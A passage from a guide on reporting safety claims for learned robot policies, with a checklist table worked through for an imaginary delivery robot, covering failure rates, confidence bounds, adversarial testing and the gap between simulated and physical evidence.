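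None of these methods can show that the unsafe set is defined correctly. A proof that a humanoid robot's torso stays above 1 metre does not rule out its arm hitting a bystander. People who did not design the system can look for missing hazards in recordings of test episodes, near misses and accidents with similar machines. If the recordings include positions and forces, the designer can recount the failures under a broader definition without repeating the tests. But if the policy, hardware or place of use changes, the old tests no longer support the safety claim.

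### What a safety claim should report

The examples in this checklist describe an imaginary delivery robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact policy | Final network, no random exploration, safety filter on |
| Unsafe set | A fall, or any contact with a person |
| Start states and conditions | Random routes in a simulated city, dry ground, daylight |
| Period that the risk covers | One delivery of at most 30 minutes |
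| Failures and episodes | 2 failures in 6,500 episodes, none of them used to choose the policy |
| Bound and confidence | Risk below 0.1% per delivery at 95% confidence |
| Correction for several tests | None, because there was one test condition and a fixed number of episodes |
| Task success | 97% of deliveries completed |
| Search for rare failures | 20,000 episodes with an adversary that controls pedestrians, 4 falls, all at kerbs |
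| Calibration of the safety critic | Predicted and observed failure rates for each group of outputs |
| Assumptions of any proof | Braking distance within 10% of the model, checked in 500 measured stops |
| Physical trials | 300 deliveries without a failure, which support a risk below 1% |
| Failures during training | 1,200 in simulation, none on the physical robot |
| Conditions not tested | Rain, ice, darkness, dogs |

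The physical trials alone support a limit of 1% for this robot. The 0.1% figure applies to the simulator, and using it for real streets requires separate evidence that the simulator reproduces the ways the robot fails.
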